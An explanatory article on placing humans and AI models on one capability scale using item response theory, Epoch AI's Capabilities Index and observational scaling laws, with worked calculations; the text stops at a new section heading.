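# Placing humans and AI models on a shared capability scale

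## What a shared capability scale is and why people would be placed on it

A capability scale is a number line on which researchers place AI models according to their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Developers publish scores on different benchmarks in different years, so a table of all models' scores on all benchmarks is mostly empty. Statistical methods can turn that table into one number per model, so researchers can compare models that nobody has run on the same benchmark. A few research groups, mostly in 2026, have placed people on the same line to see where novices and experts fall among the models.

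### Where a single benchmark stops working

A benchmark separates strong performers from weak ones only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that goes up to research level, although GPT-2 is much more capable. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, o1 and o3, two OpenAI models released four months apart, would both score near the top. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the leading models score near its maximum. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the paper's authors work, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

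A score of 0% sets an upper limit on what a model can do, and a score of 100% sets a lower limit. Neither score shows how far the model is from that limit.

The remedy comes from educational testing, and so does most of the vocabulary. A *test-taker* is anything that receives a score: an AI model, a person, or a group of people that the analysis treats as one. An *item* is a single question or task. Each test-taker has a *latent capability*, a number that nobody observes directly and that the statistical model estimates in order to explain the scores. Each benchmark has a *difficulty*, which lies on the same line and marks the capability at which the expected score is 50%. It also has a *slope*, which fixes how sharply the expected score climbs around that point. One S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, ties the three numbers together:

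expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a test-taker whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score rises to 73% if capability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 98% if it is four units higher. Each further unit adds fewer percentage points as the score saturates. If the slope doubles, the same rise in score takes half the increase in capability, so benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with shallow curves can be used to distinguish models over a wider range of capability. The slope depends largely on the mix of items. If all the items are about equally hard, a model that can do one can probably do most of the rest, and the curve is steep.

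The arithmetic is easier if we start from the score and work backwards. The *logit* of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. It maps scores between 0 and 100% onto the whole number line, so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, and 99% becomes about 4.6. In logits the curve becomes a straight line, because the logit of the expected score is slope × (capability − difficulty).

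On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the curve has to start at 25% instead of zero. The difficulty is then the point on the scale where the expected score is 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

### Comparing two models through a third

Epoch AI's published data include scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set modelled on a competition for high-school students. Llama 2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a score on GSM8K but not on OTIS Mock AIME. The reverse is true of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, has scores on both. For simplicity, we assume that both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and no guessing floor, and we set the zero of the scale at GSM8K's difficulty.

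| Test-taker | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 34% | no score | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | no score | 87% | 6.80 |

Llama 2-13B's 34% has a logit of −0.66 and GPT-4o mini's 91% has a logit of 2.31, so those are their capabilities. GPT-4o mini's 7% on the harder benchmark has a logit of −2.59, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.59 units above the model's capability, at 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90. GPT-5's 87% on the harder benchmark has a logit of 1.90, so its capability is 4.90 + 1.90 = 6.80. Llama 2-13B and GPT-5 are therefore about 7.5 units apart, although they share no benchmark in this table. The curve also gives the missing scores, which are about 0.4% for Llama 2-13B on the competition problems and 99.9% for GPT-5 on the school ones.

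The order of the three models is reliable, but the distances between them are much less so because they depend on the assumption about slopes. In the table, the step from Llama 2-13B to GPT-4o mini is 3.0 units and the step from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 is 4.5. If the competition benchmark has a slope of 2, the second step shrinks to 2.2 units, smaller than the first. Four scores are too few to determine the slopes, because letting the slopes vary leaves one more unknown than there are scores. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks, the two steps are nearly equal, at 21 and 24 points.

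The link has a second weakness. GPT-4o mini scores near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of the other, and at both extremes small differences in score translate into large differences in capability. If it had scored 4% instead of 7% on the competition problems, GPT-5's estimated capability would be 0.6 units higher. A drop from 50% to 47%, in the middle of the curve, would raise the estimate by only 0.12 units.

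### From reading tests to AI models

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch met the same problem with schoolchildren. In *On Specific Objectivity*, he recalled that in 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading ability had developed in 125 former pupils of Copenhagen schools who had struggled badly with reading. Their records held years of oral reading tests, but the schools had matched each test to the pupil's level at the time. The texts therefore usually got harder as the pupil went on, and a change in the number of errors could come from the child or from the text. In an experiment in January 1952, about 500 pupils each read two or three of the texts, and their results linked the texts to one another, the same role that GPT-4o mini plays above.

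Rasch found that the errors on any two neighbouring texts were roughly proportional, and he modelled the expected number of errors as the pupil's weakness multiplied by the text's difficulty. For questions with right and wrong answers, he used a formula that amounts to the logistic curve with the same slope for every item. Because the slopes are equal, subtracting one person's logit from another's on the same item cancels the item's difficulty and leaves the difference between the two people, which is the same whichever item they answered. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. He grasped how much it mattered only after a conversation in 1959 with the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who kept exclaiming over the way a parameter vanished from the equations. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook on applying these methods to AI, credits Rasch with the requirement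 but not the formula, which others had already used. In his foreword to Rasch's 1960 book, reprinted in *The origin of the Rasch model*, the American psychometrician Benjamin Wright traced the search for measures that do not depend on the particular questions to L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s.

Item response theory is a family of models that estimate test-takers' capability and item difficulty together. The more flexible models let the slope vary between items and add a guessing floor. They usually fit real data better but lose the Rasch model's clean cancellation, which is why the distances shift in the worked example.

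The first applications of item response theory to AI date from 2015 and 2016. After a preliminary trial with a single machine-learning technique, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), used 128 classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as the test-takers and the examples as the items. No people took part. Lalor, Wu and Yu, in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), built their scale from human answers. They recruited 1,000 online workers for each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs and asked them whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 976 and 983 respondents. A language system that then took the test was scored relative to those workers, so a score of 1.2 meant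 1.2 standard deviations above their average.

### How wide is the human range?

The large capability scales of the 2020s are based on AI models' results. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and its unit is unrelated to how much people differ. They concede that GPT-5's capability of about 2.6 is not very informative alone, and propose measuring in familiar steps, such as the 1.05-unit jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the same framework to give the numbers a reference point outside the models.

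Placing people on the scale lets us compare the gap between a novice and an expert with the gaps between successive AI models. In a well-known view popularized by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, nearly all of humanity falls within a short stretch of a very long scale. An AI system that matched the weakest person would then need to improve only a little more to pass the strongest. But in checkers, chess and Go, programs took years or decades to get from the level of a poor player to beyond the champions, which suggests a wider human range. The width of that range may well differ by domain, since almost any adult can follow an ordinary conversation but hardly anyone can make progress on an open problem in physics.

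The width of the human range matters because it determines how much time passes between an AI model that matches beginners and one that outperforms specialists. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, models would take about a year to cross a human range half as wide as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and nearly four years to cross one twice as wide as that jump. An employer or regulator who starts preparing when models reach novice level would have one budget cycle in the first case and several in the second. These times assume steady progress, and a faster or slower pace would change them even if the width stayed the same. Partly for this reason, it is also useful to express the width in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model.

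Raw percentages don't give a consistent answer about how AI compares with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that in some tests of AI agents, the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance, whereas on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, leading models scored 85–88% against roughly 70% for experts in the field. The paper attributes part of this contradiction to the choice of tasks and the choice of people. A common scale can adjust for the difficulty of the tasks but not for who was tested, so its estimate of the width of the human range is only as good as the human samples at each end.

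Those samples usually appear as *human tiers*, groups with a stated level of expertise that the analysis treats as single test-takers. A tier's score is sometimes an average over many people, but in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's tables it can also be the majority vote of five online workers or the result of one computer-science PhD student. Even when the averages are good, the gap between two tiers doesn't measure how much individuals differ. Suppose capabilities within each tier follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average expert is 2 units above the average novice. A randomly chosen novice would then be more capable than a randomly chosen expert about 8% of the time. The distance from a novice at the 1st percentile of their tier to an expert at the 99th percentile of theirs would be 6.7 units, more than three times the gap between the averages.

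Averaging scores within each tier also distorts the gap between tiers, because the curve relating capability to score isn't a straight line. If a benchmark has a slope of 1, half the experts might score 95% and half 50%, while half the novices score 50% and half 5%. The experts then average 72.5%, a logit of 0.97, and the novices average 27.5%, a logit of −0.97, which puts the tiers 1.9 units apart. Converting each person's score to a logit before averaging gives a gap of 2.9. A scale built only from the tier averages would make the human range in this case a third too narrow.

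## How models and benchmarks are fitted to one axis

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit estimates one capability per model and a difficulty and a slope per benchmark. That makes 255 unknowns, with about five scores for each unknown.

### The least-squares fit

Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with a consistent set-up. The remaining scores come from outside sources, where the prompts and supporting software often differ between models. If a model had several scores on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest. They removed models with three or fewer scores, since a model can only link benchmarks on which it has scores. They limited the main analysis to data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse.

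The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. For each score in the table, it calculates the logistic curve's prediction and squares the difference from the actual score. It then adjusts all the unknowns together to minimise the sum of these squares, which takes a few seconds. The sum also includes a small penalty for large values (regularisation). Without it, a model that scored 100% on everything would have no finite capability, because a higher capability would always bring the prediction slightly closer to 100%.

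Some scores affect a model's estimated capability much more than others. A score's influence is roughly proportional to the square of the curve's steepness at that point. The steepness is slope × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score. On two benchmarks with the same slope, a result near 50% counts about 28 times as much as one near 95%. At the same expected score, a benchmark with twice the slope counts four times as much, so a few steep benchmarks can largely determine a model's estimated capability.

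### Choosing a zero and a unit

Benchmark scores can't determine where the scale's zero lies or how long a unit is, because the curve uses only slope × (capability − difficulty). In the paper's fit, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65, and WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The result is 1 × (2.65 − 0) = 2.65, which gives GPT-5 an expected score of 93% on WinoGrande, ignoring guesswork.

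Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes the calculation to 1 × (12.65 − 10), which is still 2.65. Multiplying every original capability and difficulty by 20 and dividing every slope by 20 gives 0.05 × (53 − 0), which is also 2.65. All three versions predict the same score in every cell of the table, so more benchmark data would not help to choose between them.

Ho and colleagues fix the scale's zero and unit by convention, setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. A capability of zero therefore means an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, not an absence of capability. Each additional unit of capability raises the logit of the expected WinoGrande score by 1. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimated capabilities changed very little.

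The choice of zero and unit doesn't change the order of the models or the ratios between distances. For example, GPT-4 is 0.20 units above Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, and GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so the second gap is about five times the first in any unit. The width of the human range also stays the same if we express it as a multiple of such a gap.

### How well the curve predicts scores

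Statisticians often measure fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted model accounts for. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. In cross-validation, where they held back part of the data and predicted it from the rest, R² was 0.86, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This figure is probably higher partly because it pools all the benchmarks, so correctly predicting that easy benchmarks have high scores also raises it.

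An error of 10 points is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one, but large compared with the gaps between the top models. The ten most capable models in the paper are within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a difference of at most 5 percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Ranking these models therefore relies on averaging over many benchmarks.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A related analysis of Epoch AI's data found a second component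 of ability, which its author called "Claudiness".

Estimated capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, although neither measure is used in the fit. Users' impressions match the scale less well. In a fit that includes the sparse data from before 2023, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later progress less visible, or that the estimates for the early models are unreliable.

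The shape of the curve is also an assumption. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the predictions were about equally good, with an R² of 0.87. But the two shapes can give different distances between test-takers. Suppose three test-takers score 50%, 75% and 95% on one benchmark. The gap between the second and third is 20% shorter than the gap between the first and second on the straight line, but 68% longer on the S-curve.

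The choice of curve matters less where benchmarks overlap. A harder benchmark usually has its midpoint in the range where an easier one is levelling off, and the two curve shapes are nearly the same around the midpoint. At the very top and bottom of the scale, where fewer benchmarks are informative, the estimated distances depend much more on which curve is used.

### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

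When the paper came out in late 2025, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) used the same approach with a different zero and unit. By June 2026, Epoch AI had replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. A Bayesian fit starts with a probability distribution for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. This gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope.

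The logistic curve is still there, but Epoch AI now treats each score as a random draw around the curve's prediction. The draws follow a beta distribution, which can only produce values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, the spread of the draws is

standard deviation = 2 × σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here σ is the benchmark's noise level, which the program estimates from the data. If σ is 0.10, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The beta distribution with mean μ and this standard deviation has parameters μ × n and (1 − μ) × n, where n = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²). Because the distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch AI raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9%.

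If σ is 0.10, the scores vary as much as they would on a test of 25 independent questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, has about 16,000 questions, so chance in which questions were chosen could explain very little of that variation. Most of it would have to come from models' uneven strengths and from differences in how people run the tests.

The new noise formula also gives more influence to scores near the ceiling. With σ at 0.10, a result near 95% has roughly a quarter of the influence of one near 50%, instead of one twenty-eighth. This could matter for groups of experts, who often score near the top of a benchmark.

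The priors for capability and difficulty are flat between −50 and 50 on a provisional scale, so they barely affect the result. The slopes have a lognormal prior, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. The program estimates the width of that curve from all the benchmarks together, starting from a prior centred on 0.5. At a width of 0.5, about 95% of benchmarks would have a slope between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical one. The noise levels have a similar prior, whose typical value is uncertain and centred on 0.10. A benchmark with only a few scores therefore gets a slope and a noise level close to the typical ones, unless those scores are clear evidence for different values.

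To fix the provisional zero and unit, the difficulties have to add up to 0 and the slopes have to multiply to 1. The program then draws several thousand complete solutions, each with a value for every unknown, and converts each solution to the published scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (capability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability) / (GPT-5's capability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability)

A model's published ECI is the average over these solutions. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and under the assumptions of the fit there is a 90% probability that the true value lies inside it. The error bars in the paper can't be read this way, because Ho and colleagues found them by changing one capability or difficulty until the fit became 5% worse.

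Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 in every solution, so neither has an interval. Uncertainty about them becomes uncertainty in the other models' values. Suppose one solution has Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2, GPT-5 at 4 and a third model at 5 on the provisional scale. The third model's ECI is then 160. If another solution has GPT-5 at 4.5 and the other two unchanged, the third model's ECI is 154. These errors grow with distance from the two anchors, so they affect early models more than models close to 130 or 150, and would also affect a group of people who score far from the anchors.

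Epoch AI currently includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores are between 10% and 90%, and then uses all of its scores. This excludes a model with only four scores, all 99%, which the paper's rule of more than three scores would include. We can learn little from those scores except that the model is too good for those four benchmarks.

### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

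Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

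A model at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. On WeirdML, the logit of its expected score is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which is a score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, it is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which is a score of 72%. The last row uses the logits of 20% and 80%, which are −1.39 and 1.39, or 2.77 apart. Dividing 2.77 by each slope gives 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

The same figures show how precisely a single score can place a test-taker. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 10 percentage points moves the estimate by about 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 2 on ARC-AGI, because WeirdML covers a wider range. A small or unrepresentative human sample would therefore distort the estimate more on WeirdML.

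Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. More precisely, equal increases in ECI raise the logit of the expected score on a given benchmark by equal amounts. This does not imply that the two rises take equal effort or matter equally to users.

### The pace of the frontier

The paper's estimate that the best available models gain 0.55 units a year has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. We can convert this estimate to ECI points using the two anchors, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is at 1.81 in the paper, and GPT-5, which is at 2.65. The 0.84 units between them correspond to 20 ECI points, so the yearly rise is about 13 points. Using the October 2024 version of Sonnet, which is at 1.97, would make it 16. The conversion is rough because the data and the method have since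 changed, but the result is close to Epoch AI's current finding that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier takes about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about eleven months on one with ARC-AGI's. OpenAI's o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6, with a credible interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which spans about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, or about half a year.

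Progress was slower before reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The rate in the least-squares fit also increases in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence of an acceleration on its own, because the researchers' detection method found one in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch AI strengthens the evidence by finding a speed-up in several measures of AI progress, though it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

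In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, at 167, the highest value on the index. That is 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier. A model at 167 is expected to score 85% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI.

The frontier has probably moved since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a successor in November 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

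### When every model scores near zero

Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where very different combinations of slope and difficulty fit about equally well.

If the best model has a capability of 2.6 and scores 2% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty is 2.6 + 3.89/slope, because the logit of 2% is −3.89. The table shows the results for three possible slopes, assuming the frontier keeps rising by 0.55 units a year.

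| Slope | Difficulty | Years until the frontier reaches 50% | Lead of a group of experts who score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 units |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 units |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 units |

Scores from weaker models can't show which slope is right. A model with a capability of 2.0 has an expected score of 1.1% if the slope is 1 and 0.2% if the slope is 4, and noise easily hides a difference that small. As the last column shows, experts' lead over the best model could be 1.5 units or 6.1 depending on the slope, even though the scores would look almost the same.

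Ho and colleagues give these benchmarks much wider error bars, and compare the problem to forecasting a benchmark before scores have begun to climb steeply. The Bayesian version of the ECI should help a little, because its prior pulls a new benchmark's slope towards the typical value, but the estimate is still an informed guess until some models begin to succeed. When they do, the benchmark's estimated difficulty changes. Other estimates change too, because Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own scores have stayed the same.

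### The weight of whole-benchmark scores

The fit uses a model's average score on each benchmark and ignores how it did on individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore roughly doubles its weight. If a model's results on two equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 2.0 and 1.0, the fit puts the model near 1.5. If the second benchmark is split in half, the fit counts the 1.0 twice and the estimate drops to about 1.33, although the model's answers are the same.

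The researchers chose averages because many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions, and they wanted to cover as many kinds of task and levels of difficulty as they could. They recommend collecting question-level results and adapting the method to them. This would remove the effect of an arbitrary split, but MMLU's 16,000 questions would then outweigh those of any short benchmark unless researchers corrected for the imbalance.

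The problem also exists in a milder form without any splitting. GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath all test mathematics, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics gets credit for it four times. The Bayesian version still treats errors on different benchmarks as independent, so a model's credible interval will be too narrow if one special strength raises its scores on several benchmarks.

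### The choice of benchmarks

What "capability" means on the scale depends on which benchmarks go into it. According to Epoch AI, the current ECI combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and leaves out tests that only rank models against each other, because the method needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and that benchmarks often lack realism. They say users can repeat the fit with benchmarks they trust more, or give those benchmarks more weight, if enough models have scores on them.

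They also tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by removing some at random and repeating the fit 100 times. The frontier rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks. The test is much less informative about the lean towards mathematics, because a random subset of the benchmarks will usually lean that way too.

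Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To check this, Ho and colleagues split 19 recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score and ten on which none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result could be chance, but with so few benchmarks the test could also miss a moderate effect. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If tuning inflates models' scores, it also makes people look weaker in comparison.

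Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics scores are what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Because Epoch AI scales these indices to the level of the general one, the indices can show that a model is relatively strong in mathematics, but not whether AI models as a whole are better at mathematics than at software engineering.

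## How the axis is tied to training compute

A gap of ten ECI points means little to someone who doesn't know the models at either end. One way to make it concrete is to estimate how much more training compute would close it. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Meta trained Llama 2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

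A scaling law is a formula that relates compute to performance. Developers traditionally find one by training several models of different sizes with the same recipe and fitting a line through the results. Few researchers can afford this, and public model families, whose members share a recipe but differ in size, usually have too few members for a reliable line. The lines also differ between families because some recipes produce models that perform better with the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) builds a single law from existing models of many families. The law is "observational" because it requires no new training.

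### Observational scaling laws step by step

Ruan and colleagues started with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. All were base models, which developers have not yet tuned to follow instructions. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, compared with about four-fifths in Ho and colleagues' table.

The next step was principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the eight scores on which the models differ most, and each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores and the first three together for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as eight. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises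 mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

These percentages depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. The largest model took nearly 50,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest, so one general component would be expected to dominate. It would probably be weaker in a set of more similar models. The analysis also uses raw percentage points, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores count for more. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, run from 27% to 89%, while those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, run only from 32% to 60%.

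Compute comes in at the third step. Within each family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9:

capability = efficiency × log(training compute) + starting level

Each family has its own efficiency and starting level, so two families can have equal capability at very different amounts of compute. Capability still means the same thing in both.

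The last step links capability to a harder task, such as unscrambling words. The researchers model the logit of the expected score as a weighted sum of the three components plus a constant, and estimate the weights from models that have already attempted the task. This step doesn't require knowing a model's training compute, so it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers have not published that figure.

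### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2-7B and used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They chose tasks, such as word unscrambling and questions in Persian, where performance had seemed to jump at a certain model size. With enough models in the sample, performance followed smooth S-curves, and the components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the 47 models already had near-perfect scores.

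They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The forecasts held up reasonably well, though those for GSM8K problems without worked examples of reasoning were somewhat off. On two collections of AI agent tasks, weaker models' results accurately predicted GPT-4's score. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because only GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

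In all these tests, the researchers already knew the stronger model's scores on the standard benchmarks and used them to predict its score on another task. The tests therefore support a shared capability scale more than the link to compute. The evidence for that link is the straight-line fits within model families, and a high R² is easy to get when a family has only three or four models.

### Capability in units of Llama 2 compute

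Because capability rises with compute at a known rate within a family, Ruan and colleagues can restate any model's capability as the compute that a chosen reference family would need to match it. They use Llama 2 as the reference. If w is the efficiency of the reference family and b is its starting level, then

log(equivalent compute) = (capability − b) / w

Here capability is the weighted sum for one task, so a model's equivalent compute can change with the task. To see how much, we can apply the formula to Phi-2's scores on single benchmarks from the paper's data, using the logit of each score as the capability, without correcting for guessing. Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model with an estimated training compute of 0.23 × 10²³ FLOP.

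| Benchmark | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-70B | Phi-2 | Llama 2 compute needed to match Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 77.7% | 87.3% | 74.9% | 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU | 43.8% | 69.8% | 57.9% | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 29.9% | 49.4% | 50 × 10²³ FLOP |

Llama 2-70B used ten times the training compute of Llama 2-7B, and its MMLU logit is 1.09 higher (0.84 versus −0.25). Phi-2's logit is 0.32, which is 0.57 above Llama 2-7B's. This puts Phi-2 0.57/1.09 = 0.52 orders of magnitude above Llama 2-7B on the compute scale, a factor of 3.3. Llama 2-7B used 0.84 × 10²³ FLOP, so Phi-2's position on the scale is 3.3 × 0.84 × 10²³ = 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

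The compute result for HumanEval is about 100 times that for HellaSwag. It is also about six times the compute of Llama 2-70B, so it relies on extending the line well beyond the models used to define it. Most of the other model families follow a common pattern more closely than Phi-2, which is an extreme case. Its developers trained it largely on text that other models had written, and its compute figure leaves out the compute used to produce that text.

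### Adding compute after the fit

Ho and colleagues keep compute out of their statistical model and bring it in afterwards, when every model already has a capability. They then fit a line within each family:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The value of b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase in compute adds k × 2.30.

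Suppose two models share a recipe, so that k and b are the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

capability gap = k × ln(compute of the stronger model / compute of the weaker model)

Dividing by k and taking the exponential of both sides gives the conversion from capability to compute:

compute factor = exp(capability gap / k)

For a gap of 0.5 units and a k of 0.168, the exponent is 0.5/0.168 = 2.98 and the compute factor is about 20. The researchers had enough data to estimate k for three families, each with four models, and 0.168 is the average of those estimates. The table also includes their estimates from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and from all models with known compute. The last column is for the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

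| Source of k | k | Compute factor for 0.5 units | Compute factor for 1.05 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 65 | 6,300 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 28 | 1,100 |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 20 | 520 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 16 | 340 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 12 | 190 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 10 | 120 |

Since k is in the exponent, disagreement about its value matters more as the gap widens. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 2 results differ by a factor of 5 for the smaller gap and by a factor of 33 for the larger one. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. For the smaller gap, averaging the three families' values of k gives a compute factor of 20, while averaging their compute factors gives 31.

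The estimate from all models together is probably too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so fitting one line through all the models counts some of the gains from better recipes as gains from compute. The researchers therefore prefer to estimate k within families, even though this leaves them with very few models.

At the average k, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points using the earlier rough conversion of 0.84 units to 20 points. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to roughly 150 times the compute.

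### Better recipes

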